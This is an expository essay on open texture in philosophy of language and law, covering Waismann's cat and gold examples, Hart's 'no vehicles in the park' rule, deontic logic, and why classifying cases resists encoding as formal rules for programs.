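# Open texture: why moral and legal terms resist encoding as formal rules

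## How a norm becomes a logical rule

Ordinary words have open texture, which means that however well people know how to use a word, a case may arise where neither its past use nor the facts settle whether it applies. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named open texture in the 1940s, writing about language in general, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later brought it into legal theory. Open texture makes it hard to state a law or a moral rule exactly enough for a machine to apply. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have attempted this since the 1970s, often by rewriting legal sentences in a formal language that a program can process. Such a rewriting is called an *encoding* of the norm.

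The stock example in this field comes from Hart. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that "forbids you to take a vehicle into the public park". In its usual short form, "no vehicles in the park", it goes into logic like this:

> For every x, if Vehicle(x) and InPark(x), then Violation(x).

In symbols, the rule is ∀x (Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Violation(x)). Here x can be anything, ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

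Hart's rule concerns a person who takes a vehicle into a park. The formula omits the person and the taking, so it would also count a car that a crane had dropped on the lawn. A more careful programmer could add both. The word "vehicle" raises a different sort of problem, which even this crude formula is enough to show.

### Predicates and their extensions

Vehicle(x) is a *predicate*, a symbol that is true or false of each thing. Some predicates take several things at once, and their order matters. *First-Order Logic* (2023), an introduction for beginners, starts with the headlines "Dog Bites Man" and "Man Bites Dog". Both contain a dog, a man and a bite, but in logic the first becomes bite(dog, man) and the second bite(man, dog).

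A predicate's *extension* is the set of things it is true of. In the lecture notes *Representing Knowledge Symbolically*, "Snoopy likes Tweety" is true exactly when the pair of Snoopy and Tweety belongs to the set of pairs whose first member likes the second. Likewise, Vehicle(car) is true exactly when the car belongs to the set of vehicles. In classical logic, everything is either in that set or outside it, including borderline cases such as prams and roller skates.

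Logic does not determine which things belong to the set of vehicles, though. The string "Vehicle" is only a label in a program, so replacing it throughout with "P17" would leave every deduction just as valid.

A list could fix the extension for a private car park with forty registered cars, but anyone may bring anything to a public park, including things that nobody has invented yet. The usual alternative is to give conditions. A condition is *necessary* for a term if everything the term covers meets it, and *sufficient* if the term covers everything that meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives two examples. If every elephant has a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. On the traditional definition of a Cockney, birth within the sound of the Bow Bells is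 both necessary and sufficient. If a word has conditions that are together necessary and sufficient, a programmer can use them in place of the word without changing the extension.

The park rule gives a sufficient condition for a violation but leaves room for other violations, such as lighting a fire. On the textbook reading, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So anyone who accepts the rule, and agrees that an object is in the park and that no violation has occurred, must also accept that the object is not a vehicle. Under this encoding, a warden who allows an object into the park because it breaks no rule has therefore classified it as something other than a vehicle.

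### A car and a scooter

Now run the rule on a family car that somebody has parked by the duck pond.

1. For every x, if Vehicle(x) and InPark(x), then Violation(x). (the rule)
2. Vehicle(car). (a fact that somebody enters)
3. InPark(car). (another such fact)
4. If Vehicle(car) and InPark(car), then Violation(car). (from line 1, with the car in place of x)
5. Violation(car). (from lines 2, 3 and 4)

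This is *deduction*. If the first three lines are true, line 5 cannot be false, and no further evidence about the car, its owner or the ducks could change that. But line 2 came from a person who looked at the car and typed it in, not from the rule. That step is easy to overlook because nobody would dispute it.

Next, a six-year-old rides a small electric scooter along the path at walking pace. The fact InPark(scooter) is easy to enter, as are the facts that the scooter has two wheels, a battery and a motor, and that it carries a child. The program can still derive the equivalent of line 4, "if Vehicle(scooter) and InPark(scooter), then Violation(scooter)", but it can go no further because no line makes Vehicle(scooter) true or false.

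The program's output depends on its design. In the arrangements that *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes for coupling language models with rules, a statement that the model does not report stays "unknown", and no rule accepts or rejects it. Many logic programs instead treat whatever they cannot prove as false, so they would report no violation. That result comes from a missing line, though it resembles a ruling in the child's favour. The family car would get the same result if the clerk forgot to enter line 2.

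Collecting more facts about the scooter will not help. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) examines a distinction that the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew between two kinds of gap. A *gap of knowledge* exists when someone cannot classify a case because some of its properties are unknown, such as whether there is a motor under the scooter's footboard. Inspecting the scooter would close that gap. A *gap of recognition* exists when the concept itself is indeterminate. Someone could take the scooter apart and interview its manufacturer, and still not know whether it is a vehicle for the purposes of this rule.

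The *classification step* is deciding whether a rule's term applies to the facts. It must come before any deduction from the rule because it supplies one of the premises.

The obvious remedy is to add a definition. Hart considered one, as an example of how a judge might go wrong. Take a standard vehicle and pick out three of its features: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. Then treat the three as necessary and sufficient:

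> For every x, Vehicle(x) if and only if UsedOnLand(x) and CarriesPerson(x) and SelfPropelled(x).

The scooter meets all three conditions, so Vehicle(scooter) follows, and then Violation(scooter). But, as Hart pointed out, this definition would also force the judge to include an electric toy motor car and leave out bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the social consequences. Suppose the council dislikes that result and adds a fourth condition, a top speed above 15 kilometres an hour. A slow scooter now falls outside the definition. The reasoning is valid under both definitions, but a child with a slow scooter violates the rule only under the first.

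Hart wrote that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars", and he called this classification the heart of a judicial decision. Whoever chooses between the two definitions has already done the classifying, but earlier and for many objects at once. The choice may be a good one, but it is not deduced from the park rule. The new conditions also consist of words, which raise questions of their own, such as whether a toy wagon that would hold a toddler counts as able to carry a person. Some writers take the resulting regress as an argument against encoding as such. Silverman, who worked through a program for this ordinance, thought further definition could reduce the open texture somewhat, but that certain concepts stay indeterminate until someone applies them to a specific case, often only with the help of other vague concepts.

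### The missing premises in a lawyer's argument

Lawyers met this problem long before programmers did, and some legal traditions set the classification step out on paper. The clearest formal version is the "Subsumption Formula" that the German legal philosopher Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, wrote in predicate logic. *Subsumption* means bringing a case under a rule. The formula has a norm at the top, a description of the case near the bottom, and between them a chain of what Alexy calls semantic rules, which connect the norm's words to the words of the description. His example concerns murder in German law, and in paraphrase it goes like this:

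1. Whoever commits murder must go to prison for life.
2. Whoever kills treacherously commits murder.
3. Whoever kills by knowingly exploiting a victim's unsuspecting and defenceless state kills treacherously.
4. Whoever kills a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions knowingly exploits such a state.
5. The accused killed a sleeping person who had taken no special precautions.
6. So the accused must go to prison for life.

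Line 6 follows from the other five with the same certainty as the verdict on the car. Lines 2 to 4 are the classification step, which the car example put in one typed fact. Written out like this, they are open to dispute. A defence lawyer might attack line 4, since it is conceivable that a killer did not know the victim was asleep.

Alexy states explicitly that the deduction cannot settle such an attack. He separates the *internal justification* of a judgment (its derivation from premises) from its *external justification* (the case for the premises themselves), which may draw on every kind of legal argument. He also notes that the features of subsumption that matter here are the same in standard and non-standard logic, so switching formalisms does not remove the problem.

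Alexy seems right that the deduction matters a great deal, even though all the real decisions fall outside it. It shows which premises a judgment needs and how they have to fit together. A judge who goes straight from "he killed a sleeping man" to "life imprisonment" has skipped three claims, and the formula lets us name them.

German legal education drills students in much the same order. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal reasoning, lists the four steps: *Obersatz* (the norm under examination), *Definition* (what its elements mean), *Subsumtion* (tying the concrete facts to those elements) and *Ergebnis* (the result). Classification is thus a separate, named step, and an examiner can see when a student has left it out. *BenGER* also warns that fluent prose can hide a missing *Subsumtion*, which applies to people as much as to software.

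### "Forbidden" and "obligatory"

Perhaps the trouble comes from using the wrong logic. The park rule is about what people must not do, and the encoding so far contains nothing that means "must not". *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, adds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents the standard system, which starts from a single operator, OB, for "it is obligatory that". The operator attaches to a whole sentence p, and two others follow by definition:

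- p is impermissible when its negation is obligatory: IM p means OB ¬p.
- p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory: PE p means ¬OB ¬p.

The system adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic. If a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, then so is its "then" part: OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q). A proposition and its negation cannot both be obligatory: OB p → ¬OB ¬p. The system also has a rule that makes each of its theorems obligatory, mostly as a technical convenience.

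With a "for every x" in front, the park rule can now be written as "for every x, if Vehicle(x), then IM InPark(x)." This is an improvement because obligations can be broken. OB p does not imply p, so a program can record both that the car must not be in the park and that it is there. But p stands for any sentence, and nothing in the axioms depends on the words inside it. The program can conclude that the car's presence is impermissible because the car is a vehicle. It still lacks Vehicle(scooter), so it cannot use the rule to derive a prohibition for the scooter.

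Working systems have the same layered structure. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a language model converts traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Outer predicates for obligation, prohibition and permission express each rule's legal force, and they contain ordinary predicates for the things and actions on the road. The outer predicates do not resolve any doubt about the inner ones.

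The problem also arises in machine ethics. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) built a logic around Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Its operators for permissible, impermissible and obligatory apply to an action together with the agent's purpose, which makes it much subtler than the park rule. Given some background facts, Olson proves that murdering a rival candidate to get a job is impermissible. But the proof starts from a term, murder(jan), that somebody has supplied. Olson concedes that the logic might classify the same act as permissible if it were described as "karli destroys a collection of cells", which is also true. Unlike the scooter, which lacked a settled description, the killing has at least two true ones, and the verdict may depend on which one a person enters.

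### What remains to be settled

The founders of artificial intelligence hoped to capture all human reasoning by writing assertions about the world in something like the predicate calculus and then applying formal rules and search. Franklin (2012), in *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, reviewed fifty years of the attempt and found that the main obstacles lay more in writing the assertions than in drawing inferences from them. Early legal programs support this. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, describe a well-known 1986 encoding of the British Nationality Act in which the user must say whether the basic terms apply. A program of this type treats "aged over 65 years" and "showed good cause for a late claim" alike, as questions with a definite yes or no answer. The user therefore has to resolve the open texture,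 and two users may answer differently about similar cases.

Forty years later, the division of labour is much the same. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, encoded a Dutch provision that lets an insolvency practitioner undo deals that harm creditors, such as a director's purchase of the company car shortly before the bankruptcy. The logical part takes true-or-false inputs for whether the deal was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors and whether the parties ought to have known that it did. Language models that consult past judgments now supply these inputs. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a system that checks legal arguments with the rigour of a mathematical proof checker. Consistent with Alexy's view, they limit its guarantee on open-textured questions. The system can certify that an argument covers the required steps and that the deductive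 links hold, but the premises remain open to dispute.

If someone can write down the classification step in advance, encoding a norm mostly takes patience and good drafting. If nobody can, someone or something has to classify each doubtful case as it comes up, and the logic provides certainty only after that decision. Whether the step can be written down may depend on the word. A town council could cover many cases with a list of vehicles. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which extends the park rule to the instructions people give AI systems, expects the task to be much harder for "justice" or "helpfulness".

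## Waismann's open texture, and how it differs from vagueness

Friedrich Waismann thought that, for most words about the physical world, nobody can write out the classification step completely in advance. He argued this because he wanted to know what makes a sentence meaningful, not because he was thinking of statutes or machines.

Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group around the philosopher Moritz Schlick that tried to hold philosophy to scientific standards. Its central doctrine was the *verification principle*, which held that the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification. A statement that nobody could test even in principle therefore has no meaning. The encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle* credits Waismann with the first explicit formulation, in a German paper on probability from 1930. By July 1945 he had moved to Oxford and changed his mind. At a symposium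 that month he replied to the philosopher Donald MacKinnon with a paper, *Verifiability*, that introduced *Porosität der Begriffe*, the "porosity of concepts". Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, recounts that William Kneale, who also spoke, supplied the English name "open texture".

### The cat next door

Waismann asks how he would verify the statement "There is a cat next door". He could open the door and see a cat, then pat it and get it to purr. But if the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or died and came back to life, he could call it either a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine which is correct.

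Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. If the verification principle is true, the meaning of "There is a cat next door" lies in the observations that would verify it.
2. Observations verify it conclusively only if nothing that happens later could reopen the question of whether the creature is a cat.
3. That would take a definition of "cat" that settled what to call the creature in every possible situation.
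4. Nobody has such a definition. Someone could add a clause about giant cats and another about revived ones, but other possibilities would remain.
5. So no observations verify the statement conclusively.
6. People understand the statement perfectly well all the same, so its meaning is not a method of conclusive verification.

Waismann argued that scientific terms have open texture too, not just everyday words like "cat". His example was gold. A definition based on the characteristic lines of gold's spectrum looks absolutely precise, but it doesn't cover every possible case. A substance might look like gold and pass every chemical test for gold, yet emit a new sort of radiation. People define gold only as far as they need to tell it from other metals and alloys, so they haven't settled whether such a substance would count. Waismann concluded that nobody can define gold so that "every nook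 and cranny is blocked against entry of doubt", and he thought the same of most, though not all, empirical concepts.

As Thornton points out, the verification principle should have worked best for words like "cat" and "gold." If it failed even for things anyone can inspect, it was unlikely to work for anything more abstract.

Step 4 needs more support than Waismann gave it, though. A definition can settle cases that its author never imagined. A sign that bans anything heavier than three tonnes from a bridge already covers machines that nobody has invented. So the fact that people cannot foresee every case does not show that their definitions leave the unforeseen ones unsettled.

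Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, searched Waismann's paper for firmer grounds for open texture. One is that definitions consist of words that have open texture themselves, but this is circular because it explains open texture by more open texture. Another is that definitions hold only under normal conditions, and nobody can list everything that "normal" excludes. This argument may be circular too, if the list is endless only because its words have open texture. Waismann also appealed to quantum mechanics, in which physical things may lack definite properties, but it is hard to see how that bears on every empirical concept. Imocrante and Zanetti conclude that these grounds support only the weak thesis that the concepts people actually use happen to have open texture, not that every possible empirical concept must have it. The weak thesis is still a problem for anyone who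 has to work with existing words such as "cat" or "vehicle".

Waismann's claim about words outlasted the verification principle. Margalit remarked in *Open Texture* (1979) that no one defended complete verificationism any more.

### Tests that never end

Waismann had another reason for doubting conclusive verification, and it is easy to confuse with open texture. He imagined describing his own right hand. He could state its size, shape and colour, then its tissue, its cells and the chemistry of its bones, and he could always add more. Because a description of a physical thing is never complete, there is always another test that someone could run on it.

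Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, had already argued in *Testability and Meaning* that infinitely many predictions follow from a single statement about the world. Observers can confirm the statement more and more, though in practice they soon stop testing, but they can never confirm it completely.

Waismann tied the two reasons together. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) reconstructs his argument as saying that verification is incomplete because definitions are incomplete, and definitions are incomplete because descriptions are. Yet each problem can occur without the other. Waismann's example of endless checking was Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody could verify it by going through the even numbers one at a time, but this difficulty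 doesn't come from open texture, because there is no doubt about what counts as even or as prime.

A zoologist who has the result of every possible test on the giant cat may still not know whether to call it a cat. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's terms, open texture leaves a gap of recognition, rather than the gap of knowledge left by unfinished tests.

### What the definition requires

Waismann explained open texture mostly by example. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, drew a definition from his paper, which in slightly shorter form is:

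> A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to a.

If D means "use and facts together determine that" and ◇ means "it is possible that", this can be written as ◇∃a (¬D P(a) ∧ ¬D ¬P(a)), where ∃a means "there is an a". D P(a) is true only if speakers' thoughts and practices fix the conditions for applying P and the facts about a meet those conditions. With the giant cat, the facts are all there, but speakers have not fixed enough of the conditions for applying "cat".

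The object only has to be possible, so a word can have open texture even if everybody agrees on whether it applies to each object that now exists. "Established use" also includes any attempts to stipulate a meaning, so writing down a definition does not by itself remove open texture.

When neither how a word is used nor the facts settle whether it applies to a case, anyone who enters P(a) into a program is deciding how to use the word, even though the entry looks like just another fact.

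Scholars disagree about how many words meet the definition. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, calls open texture ubiquitous but finds no consensus on which concepts have it. Shapiro and Roberts are most confident that it applies to words for things people make, such as "car", "chair" and "house".

### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is vague when its present use has no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how language models handle unclear terms, points out that the word "tall" has one meaning, but no exact height separates tall people from the rest.

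Shapiro illustrates this pattern with a row of 2,000 cards. The first is plainly green, the last is plainly yellow, and each is so close in colour to the next that nobody can tell neighbours apart. Somewhere in the middle, a competent speaker may call a card green or yellow without misusing either word. But anyone who has called card 1,025 green should also call card 1,026 green, or take back the first verdict.

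To remove the vagueness of "tall", Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres, which a programmer could write as Tall(x) ↔ Height(x) ≥ 1.835. The number is arbitrary, but it settles the borderline cases. This works because everybody already knew that the unclear cases lay along the scale of height. With open texture, nobody knows what kind of unclear case will arise, so nobody knows where to draw the line. Waismann concluded that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

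Even the sharpened term may have a gap. People are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, and the new rule does not set a time of day for measuring height. A second rule could fix that. Shapiro and Roberts expect this process to stop when the term is precise enough for the purpose at hand, even if some doubts remain possible.

Waismann also described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". Ogleznev adds that such a possibility is no more a type of vagueness than the possibility of error is a type of error. The word "bald" is vague, but a rule that fixed a number of hairs could settle every ordinary case. Tanswell (2018), in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, imagines a person with two heads, only one of which has hair. Counting more carefully would not settle whether this person is bald, because the rule was made for people with one head.

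The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. Neither use nor the facts seem to settle how to classify a card in the middle of the row, so it may also satisfy the definition of open texture. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, admits that the definition does not separate open texture from vagueness on every theory of vagueness, including one that he has defended. He instead distinguishes them by how the cases arise, since cases of open texture typically come "out of the blue". He also suggests that "open texture" itself has open texture. The difference still matters in practice to drafters, who can settle a dispute about the middle of a known scale before a rule takes effect but cannot set a threshold on a scale they have not thought of.

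*Ambiguity* is simpler because an ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, and the reader has to choose one. A sign reading "No bats in the park" might refer to flying mammals or cricket equipment. A programmer can handle this with two predicates, Mammal_bat(x) and Cricket_bat(x), once somebody has found out which the council meant. A word can also be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of "harmful", which covers several kinds of harm. Someone who settles on emotional harm has removed the ambiguity but still has to decide how much distress counts as harmful.

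### How "mother" came apart

The philosopher Simon Blackburn, in a dictionary entry that Shapiro and Roberts discuss, illustrates open texture with the word "mother", which hardly anyone would call vague. Leaving aside adoption and stepmothers, people could once assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Egg donation and surrogacy made it possible for three different women to do these things.

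Suppose a country gives children their mother's nationality. Before in vitro fertilisation existed, two officials wrote definitions of "mother". One chose "the woman who gave birth to the child" and the other "the woman from whose egg the child grew". The definitions had the same extension, since they picked out the same woman for every child then alive, and no check against the records could have shown a difference. Then a surrogate from one country gives birth to a child who grew from the egg of a woman from another. The definitions now give the child different nationalities. Neither official had misunderstood how people used the word, but both had assumed, without any reason to mention it, that the woman who gives birth to a child is also the woman whose egg the child grew from.

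Shapiro and Roberts call such an assumption a presupposition of the word's normal use, and they think open texture often becomes apparent when a presupposition fails. The community can then repair the word's use fairly easily. It can decide the new cases, or let the word become *polysemous*, with related senses that include the new cases in some settings and exclude them in others. It can also coin terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Blackburn is probably right that it is fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother, but a registrar still has to name one on the birth certificate.

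### Gold has a nature, vehicles do not

Gold now looks like an unlucky choice of example for Waismann. From the 1970s on, many philosophers, following mainly Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, came to think that nature sets the boundaries of some words. On their account "gold" is a *natural-kind term*, which refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of what people normally call gold. Speakers do not need to know what that nature is, because they can leave it to scientists to find out. Chemists today define gold by its atomic number, 79. If the radiating metal has 79 protons in each atom, it is gold with a surprising property, and otherwise it was never gold. Either way, there is a right answer without any further definition.

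Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this, but they doubt that it is of much use. It applies only in worlds whose basic structure resembles ours, and somebody still has to say which words are supposed to name natural kinds. They also point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A council that wanted to tax vegetables would have to choose between these groupings, because botany could not settle which one the tax should use.

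The objection seems to me to succeed against Waismann's example of gold, and perhaps against his example of the cat, since ancestry and anatomy might settle whether the animal is a cat whatever its size. It is much weaker for the words typically used in rules. Vehicles have no hidden structure that a laboratory could find, and a registrar may know all the genetics of a case and still be unsure whom the law means by "mother".

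### Unknown or undetermined?

Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), makes a different complaint, that Waismann fails to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. He has grounds for this, because Waismann asks, after the cat has purred, whether he can be "absolutely certain" that his statement was true, which is a question about evidence. Waismann might lack certainty because the creature could turn out to be a clever robot. He could have that doubt even if everyone agreed that robots are not cats, so it does not depend on a gap in the meaning of "cat".

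J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher of the period, made the point about meaning more clearly. In a passage that Ogleznev compares with Waismann's, Austin imagines a goldfinch that has passed every check and then explodes, or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thought that in such a case "we don't know what to say", and that we would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. We have seen what the bird did, so the remaining doubt is about whether the word applies to it.

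Shapiro and Roberts likewise warn against relying too heavily on Waismann's talk of verification, and their definition does not involve certainty. Ben-Yami's criticism therefore looks fair as a reading of the 1945 paper, but it does not undermine their later definition. Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries, and he traces a key example to Wittgenstein, whose version he recommends instead. Thornton notes that Waismann's example of a friend who vanishes just as he goes to shake hands and then reappears resembles Wittgenstein's example of a chair that does much the same.

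A more radical opponent could deny that it is ever undetermined whether a term applies. *Epistemicists* about vagueness hold that even "tall" has an exact boundary, which nobody can know. If the same were true of "mother" and "vehicle", neither would have open texture as defined above. Even so, a programmer could encode the disputed cases correctly only by luck.

### Cases that stopped being science fiction

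Giant cats and exploding goldfinches may also seem poor evidence about ordinary words. Waismann imagined a critic who objected that such things do not happen, and replied that they might. That was enough against the verification principle, since a single possible doubt defeats a claim to conclusive verification. It is a much weaker reply to a town council drafting a bylaw about pets, which should not spend time on such remote possibilities.

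Some of the strange cases do occur, though. In 1945, a child with three candidates for its mother would also have seemed like science fiction. A few years later, Waismann gave "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a simple definition. Shapiro and Roberts observe that this definition is now outdated, because Pluto has been reclassified and astronomers have found planets around other stars.

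Legal examples of open texture are usually less strange than Waismann's. When Hart borrowed the term for law in 1961, he illustrated it with objects such as toy cars and roller skates. Ogleznev points out that these are already known to be borderline cases of "vehicle", whereas Waismann's cases are barely imaginable, and Thornton concludes that Hart and Waismann were describing different phenomena. Some newer cases, such as Segways and hoverboards, fall in between. They are familiar today but had not been invented when Hart wrote his rule about vehicles in a park. How often such cases arise for a word depends on how quickly the things around it change, which we can't learn from thought experiments.

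### Triangles, polyhedra and computable functions

Waismann held that mathematical concepts do not have open texture, and he called them *closed*. He wrote that a description of a triangle is complete once it gives the three sides. Any further detail either follows from that description or contradicts it, so a surprise like the one with the cat cannot arise.

Shapiro thinks this is not quite right even for triangles, because in some curved spaces it is unclear what counts as a straight line. "Euclidean triangle" is a better candidate. His main counterexample is "polyhedron", which he takes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

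In one attractive proof, we imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. We remove one face and stretch the rest flat. We add lines until every remaining face is a triangle, which leaves V − E + F unchanged, then take lines away in an order that also leaves it unchanged, until one triangle remains. That triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so V − E + F is 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

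A square picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 flat faces, so the total is 0. The proof fails here because the frame can't be stretched flat without overlapping itself, even after one face is removed. Whether Euler was wrong therefore depends on whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. Mathematicians had been proving theorems about polyhedra since antiquity, but neither their practice nor their definitions settled the question. Some people in Lakatos's account dismissed such shapes as "monsters". Others restricted the theorem to simpler solids or looked for a more general one that covered the monsters too. Tanswell also draws on Lakatos to argue that mathematical concepts can have open texture.

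"Computable" had a similar history. In the early 1930s it was unclear whether a function counted as computable only if somebody could feasibly work out its values. The Ackermann function has an exact recipe, but even for the small inputs 5 and 5 the calculation would need more particles than the universe contains. It was also unclear how the term applied to functions that have no value for some inputs. On today's definition, a procedure computes such a function if it gives the right value where there is one and no output where there isn't, typically because it runs forever. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that the procedure ought to indicate that there is no value. Shapiro thinks that earlier usage supported neither side, and that mathematicians kept the version that proved fruitful.

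Both words now have rigorous definitions with no apparent gaps, so mathematicians can remove the open texture from a concept that began with it. But they did this partly by deciding what each word should cover, which is why Shapiro thinks there is no definite fact about whether "computable" means the same today as it did before the 1930s.

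## Hart's core and penumbra

A judge who is unsure whether a toy car is a vehicle still has to rule for one side or the other, unlike a mathematician, who can leave open for years whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. H. L. A. Hart wanted to know what the judge is doing when making such a ruling.

Hart was a *legal positivist*, meaning he thought a rule can be valid law without being morally good. His 1958 paper defended this separation of law and morals, which he traced to the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin. He used the park rule to respond to the American *legal realists*, a loose group of the 1930s who stressed how little of a court's work is purely logical. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart thought many realists had looked at so many difficult appeals that they lost sight of how often the law is clear. Hart returned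 to the rule in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he added the term "open texture".

### Plain cases and doubtful ones

Hart argued that people can use general words to tell each other what to do only if the words have some standard instances that nobody doubts. A motor car, for example, is a vehicle if anything is. These instances make up the *core* of the rule. The *penumbra* around it contains cases where there are reasons both for and against applying the word, and no convention settles the matter. Hart placed bicycles, roller skates, aeroplanes and toy cars in the penumbra of "vehicle".

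Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, gives reasons for and against counting roller skates as vehicles. Like cars, skates make noise and can hurt people, though to a much lesser degree. Unlike cars, they are small and don't pollute the air. These facts are undisputed, but they don't settle whether skates are vehicles. As Hart put it, a toy car cannot speak up and declare itself "a vehicle for the purpose of this legal rule", so somebody has to take responsibility for classifying it.

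On Hart's account, a case is plain because it is familiar and people agree about it, not because it meets a definition. The core can therefore grow. If park wardens deal with bicycles every weekend, people may come to agree about how the rule applies to them, and bicycles would then be a plain case too. Bix doubts that this reduces the penumbra much, since people keep inventing new means of transport.

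The metaphor predates Hart's use of it. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) finds it in the American judge Benjamin Cardozo in 1921 and in Bertrand Russell's paper on vagueness two years later. The lawyer Glanville Williams also used it in the 1940s and already thought that judges make law in the penumbra.

### A choice, though not an arbitrary one

In the core, a judge can add the premise "this is a vehicle" to the rule and deduce the result. In the penumbra, the judge cannot get that premise from the rule, the facts or the ordinary meaning of the word. Hart reasoned that if the decision is rational at all, something other than deduction must make it so.

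Hart explained this by comparing two fathers. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The other takes off his own hat and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave". The second boy has to work out which details matter, such as whether to use the same hand and whether he can put the hat back on once he is inside. Hart argued that a rule in words, though it seems to spare the first boy these questions, works much like the second father's example when a doubtful case comes up. The judge has the plain case of the motor car, and must ask whether the toy resembles it "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Which resemblances are relevant depends on the rest of the law and on the purpose that the judge attributes to the rule. The judge's conclusion need not be arbitrary, but it is "in effect a choice".

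Endicott likewise describes vague words in general as applying to whatever is sufficiently similar to certain paradigms, and prototype theory in psychology gives a similar account of categories. Lawyers also have rules of interpretation, but these consist of general words that themselves need interpreting. Hart thought these rules could reduce the doubts but not remove them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real English dispute of this kind, *Garner v Burr* (1951). Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put his chicken coop on iron wheels and towed it along a road with a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, among other things, and the Lord Chief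 Justice took the Act to cover anything on wheels that a tractor was pulling.

The magistrates may have relied on the principle that a criminal statute should punish people only where it does so unequivocally. Giving effect to Parliament's purpose is also a respectable principle, and more facts about the coop would not have settled which should prevail. Hart had recognized that even the cautious reading involves a choice. A judge may keep to the meaning an ordinary person would think of because it is fairer to defendants, and Hart counted this as a social policy like any other.

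Hart argued that judges can decide doubtful cases by asking what the law ought to be without undermining the separation of law and morals, because "ought" need not be a moral word. A poisoner whose victim survives may say that he ought to have given her a second dose. Under the Nazis, a judge could choose the sentence that would best terrorise the public, and his decision would be intelligent in light of that aim, however evil.

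Judges may not always experience what they do as choosing. Lon Fuller, a Harvard lawyer and one of Hart's best-known critics, borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone asks a friend to show the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person can truthfully say "I did not mean that sort of game", even though he had not thought of gambling when he asked. Hart accepted that judges sometimes recognise what a rule requires in a new case in this way, and that it would be misleading to say they were making law. But he thought this was rare. In his view, several answers are usually about equally attractive, and the judge has to choose among them within the limits set by existing law.

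To get from an unclear word to judicial discretion, Hart also needs the premise that nothing else in the law settles the case. Even if "vehicle" leaves a case open, another rule might close it, such as one that gives defendants the benefit of any doubt. Silk makes the general point that a theory of whether borderline statements are determinate does not settle whether judges have *strong discretion*, which roughly means that the law binds them to neither answer. Endicott gives a reason to think Hart's premise often holds, which is that phrases like "clear case" and "borderline case" are themselves vague. A judge told to acquit whenever it was unclear whether something was a vehicle would still have to decide whether the chicken coop was unclear enough. The instruction would reduce the number of cases left to the judge's choice, but would not eliminate them.

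### Why nobody can settle everything in advance

In Hart's view, the council could not have drafted a rule that settled every case beforehand, because natural languages have open texture whenever people use them to talk about matters of fact. He also argued, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, that even if it could, nobody should want a rule that detailed, because lawmakers are "men, not gods" and have two handicaps.

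One reason rule-makers cannot provide for every case in advance is ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features, and rule-makers knew them all and every way they could combine, they could provide for each combination. Twenty yes-or-no features, for example, give 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, which a computer could easily store. No such complete list exists for the things that people might bring into a park.

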